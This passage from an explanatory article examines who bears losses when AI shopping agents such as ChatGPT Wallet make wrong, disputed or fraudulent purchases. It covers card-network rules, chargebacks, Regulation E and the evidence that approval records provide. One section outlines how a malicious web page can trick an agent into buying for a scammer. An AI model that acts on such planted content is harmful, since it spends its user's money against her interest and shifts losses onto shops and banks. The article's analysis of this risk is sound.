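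Few people would bring that claim over a pair of headphones. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms of service, OpenAI's terms require individual arbitration and rule out class actions, so users couldn't easily combine small claims.

### The user denies approving a purchase

A user might deny making a purchase because a thief got into her account, because her child used her phone, or because she forgot or is lying. Her bank can't tell which at first. Visa added requirements for agent payments in April 2026, but online purchases that users deny making still fall under the same dispute condition as before, according to TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*.

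Under the ordinary rules for online purchases, the merchant usually bears the loss from fraud. At the panel Kahn covered, Ben Leventhal, who runs the restaurant rewards company Blackbird Labs, said merchants would probably also bear it when an agent makes the purchase.

If someone else made the purchase without the user's authority, federal law limits her loss to $50 on a credit card. The limit on a lost or stolen debit card is also $50 if she reports it within two business days, but it rises if she waits longer. Visa's and Mastercard's zero-liability policies usually waive these amounts.

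ChatGPT Wallet's security check and the record it creates should make false denials harder. But the shop needs that record to defend itself, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained how a shop would get it. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, says most consent records still don't reach merchants automatically. A dot pays through an ordinary card form, so the shop may not know the check happened.

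The check might also justify moving the loss to the bank. When a bank confirms an online buyer's identity through 3-D Secure, the card industry's standard check, the bank generally takes over the fraud risk from the shop. OpenAI and the card networks don't appear to have said whether the wallet's check has the same effect. If it did, shops would have a good reason to admit dots, but banks might have a reason to decline payments made by dots.

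### A malicious web page tricks the agent

Agents act on what they read, so a malicious page can mislead one into a purchase its user doesn't want. Who pays for it depends on the seller and on whether the user receives the goods. If a fake shop takes the money and sends nothing, the user can make an ordinary claim for goods not received, and if the shop has disappeared, its payment processor usually absorbs the loss. If the agent orders from an honest shop for someone else's benefit, the user will report fraud and the shop may lose both the goods and the money. If the agent overpays for something that does arrive, the user will probably bear the loss.

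The law is least clear when the user's own agent made the payment. Regulation E treats a debit payment as unauthorised if a thief obtained the card or login from the consumer through fraud. But a thief who tricks an agent may never obtain either, because the agent makes the payment for the thief with credentials the user willingly gave it. No US court appears to have decided whether such a payment is authorised.

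ConductAtlas found in June that no company in agent payments had published terms specifying who bears the loss when a scam merchant manipulates an agent. OpenAI launched its wallet five months later, and its announcement doesn't appear to address the question.

Visa's tokens are of limited help when the right agent uses the right token to make a wrong purchase. A user reviewing the order may notice something strange, but she could still approve a purchase from a fake shop that looks normal. Norman Menz, who runs the cybersecurity company Flare, told the Fortune panel that agents would "magnify the problem exponentially", referring to online fraud. He sells protection against such fraud and, in Kahn's account, gave no figures.

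### What the approval record can prove

The wallet's record should settle whether a user approved a particular basket. Visa's added token data should help show which agent paid, where and for whom. Visa's *Security and Trust* also describes separate identifiers for agent purchases, so that banks can apply different risk rules to them.

None of this necessarily shows whether the agent did what the user asked. To find out, someone has to compare the basket with her original request. The mistake is obvious if she asked for noise cancelling and the headphones don't have it, but if she asked for a comfortable pair, no record can settle the dispute. Visa requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days, though TinyFish points out that these don't preserve the agent's reasoning.

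For now, the record protects shops and OpenAI more than it protects users. A user who overlooks an error has still approved the purchase with her fingerprint. OpenAI also keeps the evidence, although it has an interest in the outcome if she blames the dot.

Full delegation would weaken the record because the user would approve an instruction rather than the specific items in a basket. Wagman expects and welcomes full delegation, since she considers an agent that needs approval every time only "a faster checkout button". Google's signed mandates would preserve the user's limits, but she argues a signature can't prove the agent interpreted those limits correctly or acted in the user's interest.

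### Rules for agent payments published in 2026

Visa released its framework for agent payments on 18 April (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026, *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*). Its main rulebook now requires identity checks and the use of the token issued for the agent, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Goodwin says companies offering agent payments must also register with Visa, authenticate users' instructions, enforce the limits users set and keep records. Following the rules probably protects a company from Visa's fines, but customers can still sue it.

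Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention AI agents when FBT Gibbons reviewed them, in or after April. Mastercard instead sets requirements for agents through programmes such as Agent Pay. TinyFish found no dispute category for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. A bank therefore has to fit an agent's mistake into a category for something else, such as fraud or faulty goods.

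EMVCo, the technical body that six card networks own, published a draft framework for agent payments on 1 September. It covers repeat purchases, where a merchant needs to know whether a later order falls within the user's original permission. The draft imposes no new requirements on merchants, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. Chargeflow reported in November that no law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain was written for agent purchases.

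### Who might agree to pay

Lawyers disagree about how much liability banks face. Lande warned in *New Reg E Liability* (2026) that AI could "dramatically increase bank liability" under the debit card rules. Goodwin considers the question largely settled in the banks' favour, because customers are responsible for agents they give their credentials to. Goodwin's reading is closer to the current rules, but they could change. The debit card law dates from 1978 and assumes that "a human authorizes every transfer", according to Backbase's *Agentic payments and the liability gap, with Consumer Bankers Association's Kelvin Chen* (2026).

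Banks don't have to wait until it is settled who pays for a wrong purchase. Goodwin notes that they can restrict or forbid the use of their cards for agent payments, in which case Visa and OpenAI would lose those customers' purchases.

Merchants face more uncertainty. Courtney Robinson of Akoya, a company that connects financial accounts, told the Fortune panel that liability was "wide open right now and being negotiated company to company". Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* calls the division of liability between merchant, bank and agent company "largely unresolved" for anything beyond straightforward fraud.

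Goodwin says large merchants can use contracts to make the agent's operator responsible for a wrong purchase, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. ChatGPT Wallet works without merchant contracts, so most shops have no agreement that would let them recover their losses from OpenAI.

American Express has gone furthest towards accepting the cost. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that the company has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents on its network. It isn't clear whether dots qualify. Apetrei reports only that wallet purchases keep the card's usual protections, subject to its terms.

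Visa would find a similar promise harder to afford. It earns about 25 cents on the headphones, so one full refund would cancel its revenue from 600 purchases. American Express usually keeps the bank's share of the fee as well. OpenAI's old 4% commission could have covered refunds on one purchase in 25, but OpenAI now has no income from purchases.

Visa could also change who pays. When the card industry introduced chip cards, it made whichever party hadn't adopted the chip bear certain counterfeit losses, and Wagman credits this with pushing companies to upgrade. Visa could similarly protect shops that check an agent's identity through its system, which would give them a financial reason to use it. OpenAI couldn't impose such a rule on banks. Visa doesn't appear to have announced one, though its *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) lists liability among the things that still need to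 evolve.

The chargebacks that merchants pay for also help Visa compete with stablecoins because, as FBT Gibbons notes, Coinbase's x402 standard gives consumers no way to reverse a payment.

### Error, fraud and dispute rates

OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard don't appear to have published any error, fraud or dispute rates for agent purchases. TinyFish reports that Visa announced live purchases in July with more than 30 European banks and four merchants, but gives no dispute figures.

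Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a charge, so purchases made on ChatGPT Wallet's first day could still lead to chargebacks in mid-March 2027. A low chargeback rate published before then would probably be an underestimate.

The most useful figures would compare disputes over agents' orders with disputes over people's own orders for similar goods at the same shops, and would separate mistakes from fraud. If most disputes came from users who regretted a purchase, clearer approval screens and easier returns might be enough. If most came from agents being tricked, banks would have good reason to decline agents' payments until OpenAI fixed the problem.
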